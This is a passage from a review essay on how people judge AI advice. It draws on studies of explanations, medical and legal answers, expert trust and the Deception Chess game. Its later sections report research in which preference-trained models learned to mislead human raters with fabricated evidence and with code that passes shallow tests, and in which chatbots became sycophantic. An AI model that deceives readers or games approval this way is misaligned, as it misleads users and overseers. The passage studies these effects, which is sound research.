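In *reflect-and-rephrase*, a model compares the original response with several other answers to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to make doubtful steps visible. This raised the score on both sets of mathematics problems for all three models, by 0.02 to 0.08. If one solution adds two numbers and another multiplies them, at least one must be wrong, and the reader can see which step to check. The method did not reliably help with general knowledge. Several answers can repeat the same false claim, and if they disagree about a fact, the model may have no way to tell which is right.

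In *Oracle-rephrase*, a model breaks the justification into separate claims, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fact-checks them, labeling each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten justification includes a note beside each doubtful claim. On general-knowledge questions, this raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09. Among one model's wrong answers that raters had accepted when they saw no justification, the share they caught rose from 29% to 51%.

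The stronger model in this method could have answered the question itself. The result is still useful because it separates errors that readers miss because the wording is unclear from errors they miss because they lack the facts. Rewording helps little if the reader lacks the facts, but a note can tell them that a claim is false. The notes are only as reliable as the checker, and a reader who can't judge the original claim may be no better at judging the note.

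### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations clearly helped people catch mistakes in a series of maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

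The path did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. Following the path takes only slightly less effort than solving a small maze, but far less than solving a large one. In terms of the bike battery calculation, the path lowered *c*, the effort of a check, and made checking more attractive than guessing or doing the whole task.

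The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. People who got the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who got no explanation, because following the directions through the maze took so much work. In another version, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and the colour showed them where the mistake was, but the result suggests that people will reject bad advice once the mistake is obvious.

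In another experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and over-reliance was lower at the higher rate. This supports their view that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort, and not only because explanations make them too trusting.

The researchers designed the mazes so that every wrong answer had a visible fault, but advice from a chatbot is rarely so easy to check. Readers can't see an error in a paragraph about medicines unless they know which facts to test. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that list the features behind a prediction. These reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, the opposite of the pattern with the mazes. Both results make sense if a list of features helps only people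 who already have a good idea of the answer, while anyone can test a path through a maze.

The explanations people prefer may not be the ones that best help them catch mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, presented reasoning in six formats to 50 people and planted a single error in some examples. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they often had high trust in the reasoning and little willingness to check it.

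### Arguing for one side or both

A justification normally gives only reasons the answer is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people do better if they also see reasons it might be wrong. They asked 80 people, split into five groups, to judge whether claims were true. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw passages from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, which was right 78% of the time.

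| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Correct overall | 59% | 73% | 74% |

People who read the explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took less than half the time (1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53). But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people who saw only the claim.

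A fourth group saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no verdict. This reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but the group was no more accurate than people who read the passages alone. Neither was the final group, who saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

Reading arguments for and against a claim helps if one of them is visibly bad. In one example, the claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had already visited, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A reader can reject this argument without knowing any astronomy. If both arguments are plausible, the reader still has to find out which one is factually correct.

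Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, made the comparison with problems that people could seldom solve themselves. They gave high-school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each of the 125 participants saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace instead. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One group's explanations defended the answer, and the other's gave arguments for and against it. The table also gives the sensitivity, d′, calculated from the acceptance rates.

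| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

*False trust* is the share of wrong answers among the answers people judged right. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase it, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and the full trace improved d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, as much as the two-sided explanation did. Only the one-sided explanation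 raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and by less than four percentage points. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones mainly made people more cautious. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 11 points and acceptance of right answers by six, while d′ rose only from 0.44 to 0.54. One reason may be that the model had to argue against every answer, right or wrong, so the presence of an objection wasn't evidence that the answer was wrong. In arguing against a correct solution to an integral, for example, the model warned that someone might get a sign wrong or forget to halve the result. The solution contained neither mistake, but a reader who couldn't follow the calculation would have had no way to know that.

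People who said they couldn't solve a problem did benefit somewhat from explanations. They judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided version, 56.7% with the two-sided version and 58.9% with the full trace. Even the best result is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A later section covers debates, in which models can answer each other's points.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

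The reasons shown with an answer may have played no part in producing it. In the exam experiment, the one-sided explanations came from a model that had not produced the answers and was told to explain why each one was correct. Participants still said 83.0% of the time that these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues similarly got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A trace written before the answer is more likely to reflect the real reasoning, but it isn't a reliable record either. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that made no sense to a reader. Several companies also show users only a summary of the trace, which may leave out the step that went wrong.

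A reader can still check such a justification as an argument, which is why Fok and Weld don't require explanations to be faithful. Anyone can divide 213 million by 430 million and see that Brazil has about half the continent's people, whether or not the model did the division. But the reader has to check the facts as well as the reasoning. The argument that the tablets are safe because the lemon drink contains no paracetamol is logical, but its premise is false, and the reader can only find that out by checking the packet.

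## Readers who know less than the adviser

People usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so those who need it most are often the least able to judge it. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) applies it to people who use AI to diagnose themselves. They aren't trained to interpret symptoms or weigh one possible illness against another, so they have little independent basis for checking a recommendation.

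### Trusting an expert without checking

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be rational to rely on an expert without checking the expert's evidence. Nobody has time to master medicine, tax law and plumbing, and a person who worked everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who asked. Experts rely on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

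Hardwig called this kind of trust blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, thinks that goes too far. In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), he agrees that laypeople usually lack the expert's reasons, but says they can have their own reasons to think the expert has good ones. A patient may not understand why a surgeon recommends an operation, but may know that the surgeon has done it successfully many times.

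Hardwig's argument supports relying on a chatbot that is right more often than the reader would be. But a reader who sensibly accepts all of its answers will also accept the wrong ones. To do better, the reader needs evidence about which answers to trust.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't become an expert before having to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

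- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified people think of the experts, including their credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A chatbot user can be in the same position, for example when two chatbots disagree or when a chatbot contradicts a doctor. More often the user has only one answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

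Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from an argument. In *direct* justification, the novice has good grounds for accepting the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In *indirect* justification, the novice can't do this but infers from how two experts argue that one of them knows more. For example, one expert may answer every objection while the other answers none.

Direct justification is difficult because many premises are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice may not understand the words, or may understand the claim but be unable to assess it. A chatbot is very good at removing the first obstacle. It can replace "hepatotoxicity" with "liver damage" and explain any term the reader asks about. But a reader who understands the sentence "these two ingredients don't interact" still doesn't know whether it is true, and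 may mistake understanding it for having checked it.

Indirect justification works even less well with a chatbot. Goldman mentions quick, smooth replies as a possible sign that an expert has already thought about the objections, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, so its manner is almost no evidence of what it knows. It also faces no rival who might expose its mistakes, unless somebody sets up a debate, which a later section covers.

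**Agreement.** A second opinion is useful only if the second adviser might have noticed the first one's mistake. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim, X the first adviser's statement that H is true, and Y the second adviser's agreement. Then

odds of H after both = odds before × P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

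The last fraction compares how often the second adviser agrees with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers is no better evidence than the guru's belief alone.

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler thinks the landlord and the tenant are equally likely to have to pay. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time answers that the landlord does, the chance that the landlord has to pay rises to 90%. The table shows how much a second opinion adds, using rates chosen for illustration.

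| Second adviser | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the landlord pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally accurate | 90% | 10% | 98.8% |
| Another model with similar training | 95% | 60% | 93.4% |
| Exact copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Asking a second model is a weak check because companies train their models on much of the same text, so a mistake that is common on the web can turn up in all of them. Asking the same model again is even weaker, since the models in the dosing study were far more consistent than accurate. The tenant would learn more from a housing charity that had read the law for itself.

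**Credentials.** Language models do very well on exams, and even in 2023 GPT-4 beat the pass mark on practice papers for the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. But people can infer a lot from a doctor's exam results partly because the doctor has also examined patients under supervision. A model can pass without being good at the rest of the job. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time instead of receiving a complete case. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Published tests like this one can help a reader choose a chatbot, but the reader can't use them to identify which of its answers are wrong.

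**Interests.** Goldman thinks novices can often find out about an expert's interests even when they can't follow the expert's work. He cites research on economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot earns no fee from an operation, but the company behind it may want users to come back, and may train it on their approval. Readers can know about this bias in general without being able to see it in a particular answer. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the other experts have it too.

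Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be the novice's best evidence. For example, few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether one happens when an astronomer said it would. A later section discusses when chatbot users can learn from results this way.

Some philosophers object that novices need expertise even to apply Goldman's tests. To discount a second opinion, for example, novices have to know how the second adviser reached it. With chatbots this is often impossible, since companies disclose little about what they train their models on. Published tests and track records still help people decide how far to trust a chatbot in general, but someone reading a single answer has to rely mostly on its argument, and can check only the parts that don't require expertise.

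### Inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well people without medical training notice inaccurate medical answers. They took questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then selected 30 GPT-3 answers rated accurate, 30 rated low for accuracy, and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing the source.

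| | Accurate AI answers | Poorly rated AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People accepted nearly as many of the poorly rated AI answers as the accurate ones. If every poorly rated answer counts as wrong, the acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.5. But some of these answers were only doubtful, so accepting them wasn't necessarily a mistake. An answer counted as poorly rated even if one doctor said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". The doctors' answers may have scored badly partly because some were terse and clumsily written. The participants also had none of the illnesses in question, and GPT-3 is very old.

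In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Doctors also used the source as a shortcut. Those who knew which answers came from an AI rated them lower than the human ones, while ratings from other doctors who didn't know showed no significant difference between the two.

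More recent work also suggests that laypeople judge medical answers by qualities other than accuracy. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople rate how clear, usable and trustworthy three models' answers to 30 medical questions from Reddit were, while five doctors rated the answers' accuracy and possible harm. The laypeople gave all three models similar, favourable ratings, though these aren't directly comparable with the doctors' ratings because the criteria differed. In a study in urban India, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), participants often considered whether the chatbot talked like their own doctors. Many saw advice to rest as doing nothing, and some thought a consultation without a prescription had no value. A patient who judges advice this way might reject a correct answer about a cold and accept unnecessary antibiotics.

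### Wrong judgments and missing facts

People can get bad results from a good model by leaving out facts it needs or by failing to recognise the right answer when they get it. In a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK, Bean and colleagues found evidence of both. Each participant read descriptions of medical situations and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home.

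*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given the full case descriptions identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People using a model did no better on either measure than people using their ordinary resources.

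The conversations help to separate the two failures. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, so the success rate fell by about 29 percentage points before a relevant condition appeared on the screen, and by at least another 31 between then and the participant's answer. Participants often didn't use a right answer they had been shown, but this wasn't purely a failure to spot errors, because the models often suggested several conditions and participants had to choose among them.

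Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, attribute the trial's result largely to incomplete or misleading information from participants, but this can explain only the first drop. Their study does show that better questions help. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an AI based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average, where a list counted as accurate if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported from a healthcare provider. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the AI's list, not whether users drew the right conclusion from it.

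Users can't be expected to mention a fact if they don't know it matters. Hua and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". ChatGPT replied with a long list of advice about fluids and bland food, and asked about medical conditions only at the end. If the person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. The advice might all be right for food poisoning, so the reader would find nothing wrong with it. Someone too ill to read to the end would never see the question about medical conditions.

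Hua and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July 2026 on four scenarios that began with a vague message like this one. In nine of the 12 cases, the model gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were instructed to ask questions first, none gave such advice early. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Each case ran only once, so the results show that the problem persists in newer models but not how common it is.

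The way people describe their symptoms can also mislead a model. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the model was much more likely to change its recommendation in borderline cases if friends or family had played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care. The test format also affects measured accuracy. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five frontier models chose the right level of urgency for 66.1% of realistic patient messages when they had to answer in an exam format, and for 72.0% when they could reply naturally. Natural replies are closer to how people use chatbots, but even then the models chose the wrong level of urgency for more than a quarter of the messages.

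It is better for the model to ask for a missing fact, as a doctor does when taking a history, because reading the advice more carefully would do little to make up for it. Hua and colleagues cite an old study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### Legal advice and misplaced confidence

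Legal advice is hard for laypeople to judge because the answer can depend on the country, the exact wording of a contract or a deadline that has already passed. In 2025, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues reported three experiments in which 288 people read legal advice from lawyers and from a language model. When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. In the third experiment, people could tell the two sources apart somewhat better than chance.

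The lawyers used more words but simpler language, so the model's more complex language may have sounded more expert. Trusting advice for that reason would be an unreliable form of Goldman's indirect justification. But the experiments compared sources and didn't test whether people could tell good legal advice from bad, and preferring the model's advice is a mistake only if the lawyers' advice was better. Recognising the author wouldn't be enough to judge the advice, because a tenant who knows that a chatbot wrote the answer still doesn't know whether the landlord has to pay for the boiler.

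Many people overestimate what they know, unlike Goldman's novices, who know that they are novices. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems and advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed them the AI could be wrong helped them judge their own ability more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately, but it could have the opposite effect on reliance among people who had underestimated themselves.

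Overconfidence can therefore make people reject good advice, but Yazan's participants accepted more bad advice on topics that felt familiar. Which of these happens probably depends on what people already believe. A tenant who is wrongly sure that tenants pay for repairs may dismiss a chatbot's correct answer, and may become even more confident if the chatbot gives the same wrong answer.

### Experts shown wrong advice

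Experts have more ways to catch an error, but wrong advice can mislead them too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and citations given by an AI called CORA and could change their own answers. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, separates the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

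| | Decisions | Physicians correct alone | Physicians correct after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| All | 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

CORA helped a lot overall, but on the questions it got wrong, the physicians did worse after seeing its answer. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so they would have scored higher by accepting everything it said. Their expertise did give them some ability to tell good advice from bad. They changed their answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and 35.4% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. In the hotel review experiment, where participants had no special expertise, the corresponding rates without highlights were almost equal.

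Much of this ability disappeared when the physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer. They then adopted right advice 76.9% of the time, but gave up their own right answer for wrong advice in 15 of 23 cases (65.2%). When they saw no supporting citation, the figures were 34.0% and 8.0%. Chanda and colleagues argue that apparent support makes physicians less able to resist wrong advice. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the support at random. Some physicians may have found the answer convincing before they looked at the citation, and judged the citation more generously as a result.

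Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice, but not reliably. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, each group assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The suggestions were ratings of images rather than text, and a chatbot's written reasons might make errors easier or harder to notice.

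Some expertise may be enough to benefit from good advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Bean's participants also worked from written descriptions but gained nothing from the models. The students probably knew better which details to mention and which suggestions fitted the case, although the two trials used different cases and asked for different answers. The results don't show how well the students would have resisted a wrong diagnosis from the model.

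Other professionals have similar difficulties. In a field experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose one business problem that they expected the AI to handle badly. Consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without. The consultants analysed business problems for a living, but the AI had produced a persuasive analysis that missed something in the evidence.

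Programmers can run the code an AI gives them, but a program that works may still be insecure. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, some of them students, several security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their instructions produced code with fewer security flaws. The assistant dates from before ChatGPT, and current models write much better code, so the error rate is out of date. The mismatch between security and confidence is harder to dismiss, because running a program successfully doesn't reveal a vulnerability that nobody has tried to exploit.

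Experts also ask harder questions. A dermatologist is unlikely to ask a chatbot what eczema is, but may ask about a rare disease they last saw as a student. On that question, the dermatologist is closer to a novice and may overestimate their ability to judge the answer.

### Deception Chess

Choosing between advisers is harder if some of them are lying. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an experiment with chess players, and members of the forum LessWrong played a few games of it, called Deception Chess. A weak player faced an opponent who would normally win, and got help from advisers strong enough to beat that opponent. Some advisers were honest, while others wanted the player to lose. The player knew this but not which were which. The games were meant to resemble a future in which people must use advice from AI systems that know more than they do and may be deceiving them.

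Chess advice is easy to check in some ways. All the pieces are on the board, so an adviser can't mislead the player by hiding a fact, as a chatbot can by leaving out an ingredient. The player can also ask why a move is good, get a sequence of likely replies, and follow it on the board. But a dishonest adviser can recommend a move whose flaw appears only two moves further ahead than the player can see.

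Goldman's other tests don't help much either. If two of three advisers are lying and recommend the same bad move, the majority is wrong. All the advisers are strong players, so a reader can't identify the liars by rating, and the liars hide their interests. Even a track record can mislead, because a liar can give excellent advice for 20 moves and then bad advice on the move that decides the game.

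A player who is good at choosing advisers can still lose. If a game has ten critical moves and the player picks sound advice 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is only about 35%. A handful of games is too small a sample to estimate how often real players get every critical move right, and the result also depends on how well the advisers argue.

An honest adviser is also at a disadvantage, because the real reason for a strong move may be a long sequence of moves that the weaker player can't follow, and a simplified version may leave out the part that makes the move work. A dishonest adviser can give whatever reason the player will find easiest to believe, whether or not it's true.

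## Subtle errors and advice trained to win approval

A dishonest chess adviser can pick moves whose flaws the player is almost sure to miss. A chatbot's mistakes can be just as hard to see even when nobody has tried to hide them. Developers may have fixed the obvious mistakes, which leaves the reader better off even though most of the remaining ones are subtle. They may also have trained the model to give answers that people approve of, whether or not the answers are right, which can leave the reader worse off.

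### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Eighty of the errors are obvious, such as a dose of 50 tablets, and readers catch 80% of these. The other 20 are subtle, like the answer about the lemon drink, and readers catch 10%. A newer model makes 8 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and readers catch the same share of each kind.

| | Older model | Newer model |
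|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 66 | 7.4 |
| Share of errors caught | 66% | 41% |
| Errors missed | 34 | 10.6 |

Readers catch a smaller share of the newer model's errors, but they miss only about 11, compared with 34 for the older model. The share fell because most of the errors readers used to catch are gone, not because readers became careless or the model became more deceptive. Anyone who compared the two models by catch rate alone would wrongly prefer the older one.

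But checking now stops only about seven errors with the newer model, compared with 66 with the older one. A reader has to check about 135 answers to catch one error, up from 15. Someone who accepted everything the newer model wrote would let 18 errors through, which is still fewer than a reader would miss when checking the older model's answers. Of the 11 or so errors that get past a reader who checks the newer model, nine are subtle, so more reading of the same kind would hardly help. The reader would need a better check, such as looking at the list of ingredients on the packet.

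This pattern depends on developers removing obvious errors faster than subtle ones. They probably do, because obvious errors are easier for developers to find too. The pattern may partly explain why the raters in the study by Zhu and colleagues caught a smaller share of the more accurate models' mistakes. But training that makes errors more convincing could also reduce the share caught, and readers would then miss more errors. If training turned 30 of the older model's obvious errors into subtle ones, the model would still be right 90% of the time, but readers would miss 55 errors instead of 34.

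### How approval can reward persuasion

Companies commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a form of preference training. People rate or compare answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to check whether the answers are true, so the reward model also learns any mistakes in the raters' judgments.

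Suppose raters approve of 80% of right answers, 60% of wrong answers with a convincing argument, and 30% of wrong answers with a clumsy one. When the model knows the answer, it gets the most approval by being right. When it doesn't, it can double its approval rate by arguing convincingly for a wrong guess. Raters could remove this incentive by preferring "I don't know" to a convincing wrong answer, but they would have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

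A model trained on approval can get a higher reward by giving misleading answers, even if nobody intended to reward them. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought that a tool would have nothing to gain from misleading its user.

### Testing whether training makes errors convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged answers from models before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

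For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward was like the judgment of a hurried human reviewer, since people in a pilot study had typically judged a program by writing two or three simple tests.

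Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and how much their approval of all answers rose.

| | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
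|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but people accepted 24.1 percentage points more of its wrong answers in the first reading comparison and 18.3 points more in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model can't have looked more convincing just because it failed on harder questions.

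People's comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One faulty program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3%, but its code was easier to follow and it often failed a reviewer's first test.

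Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training with a reward that imitated human approval. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and concluded that bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, although the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to check the shortened stories, judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples no longer contained enough information to answer the questions.

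The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but had almost no way to reward it for being right. The model being trained couldn't answer most of the questions, and the reward model couldn't detect when it guessed. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

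The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense code that people found hard to read, but they didn't rerun the training.

Chandna and colleagues did rerun the reading task with the reward from general preferences. With the original code, they reproduced Wen and colleagues' result, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped slightly. They then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, the level expected from guessing.

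They also tried the newer model and instructions with the shortened stories. Accuracy fell back almost to chance, but it no longer declined as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn right answers, but the older model or instructions must also have contributed to the original decline.

In a reply published with the critique, the original authors said that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, but had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They added that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and also shorten them. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

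The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Raters often judge answers without reading the sources, but a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would normally let it read the stories. The original experiment is best read as a test of training a model mostly on questions it can't answer. Such questions do arise, for example when a patient leaves out a fact that decides the diagnosis, but they are unlikely to make up nearly nine in ten of a company's training examples.

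Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study that involved people, and they didn't retrain a model with the other reading reward. Their repaired model made fewer errors, but nobody measured how convincing the remaining errors were. A model that is right 70% of the time could still have learned to argue more persuasively in the other 30%. The size of the effect that Wen and colleagues found is a poor guide to commercial chatbots, but the critique doesn't show that the effect is absent.

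### Advice that agrees with the reader

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their own users, who are often less careful than paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for weakening the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

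*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the preference data. If raters tend to choose answers that accept the premise of their question, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores. Training the chatbot to maximize those scores then makes it agree more often, including with false premises.

Readers often notice an error in a model's advice because it conflicts with something they believe. Sycophancy weakens this check when the reader's belief is wrong, which is when they need it most. If the tenant with the broken boiler writes, "I know I have to pay for this myself, but which repair is cheapest?", a sycophantic chatbot will compare the repairs without correcting the mistake. The answer fits the tenant's belief, so nothing in it looks suspicious.

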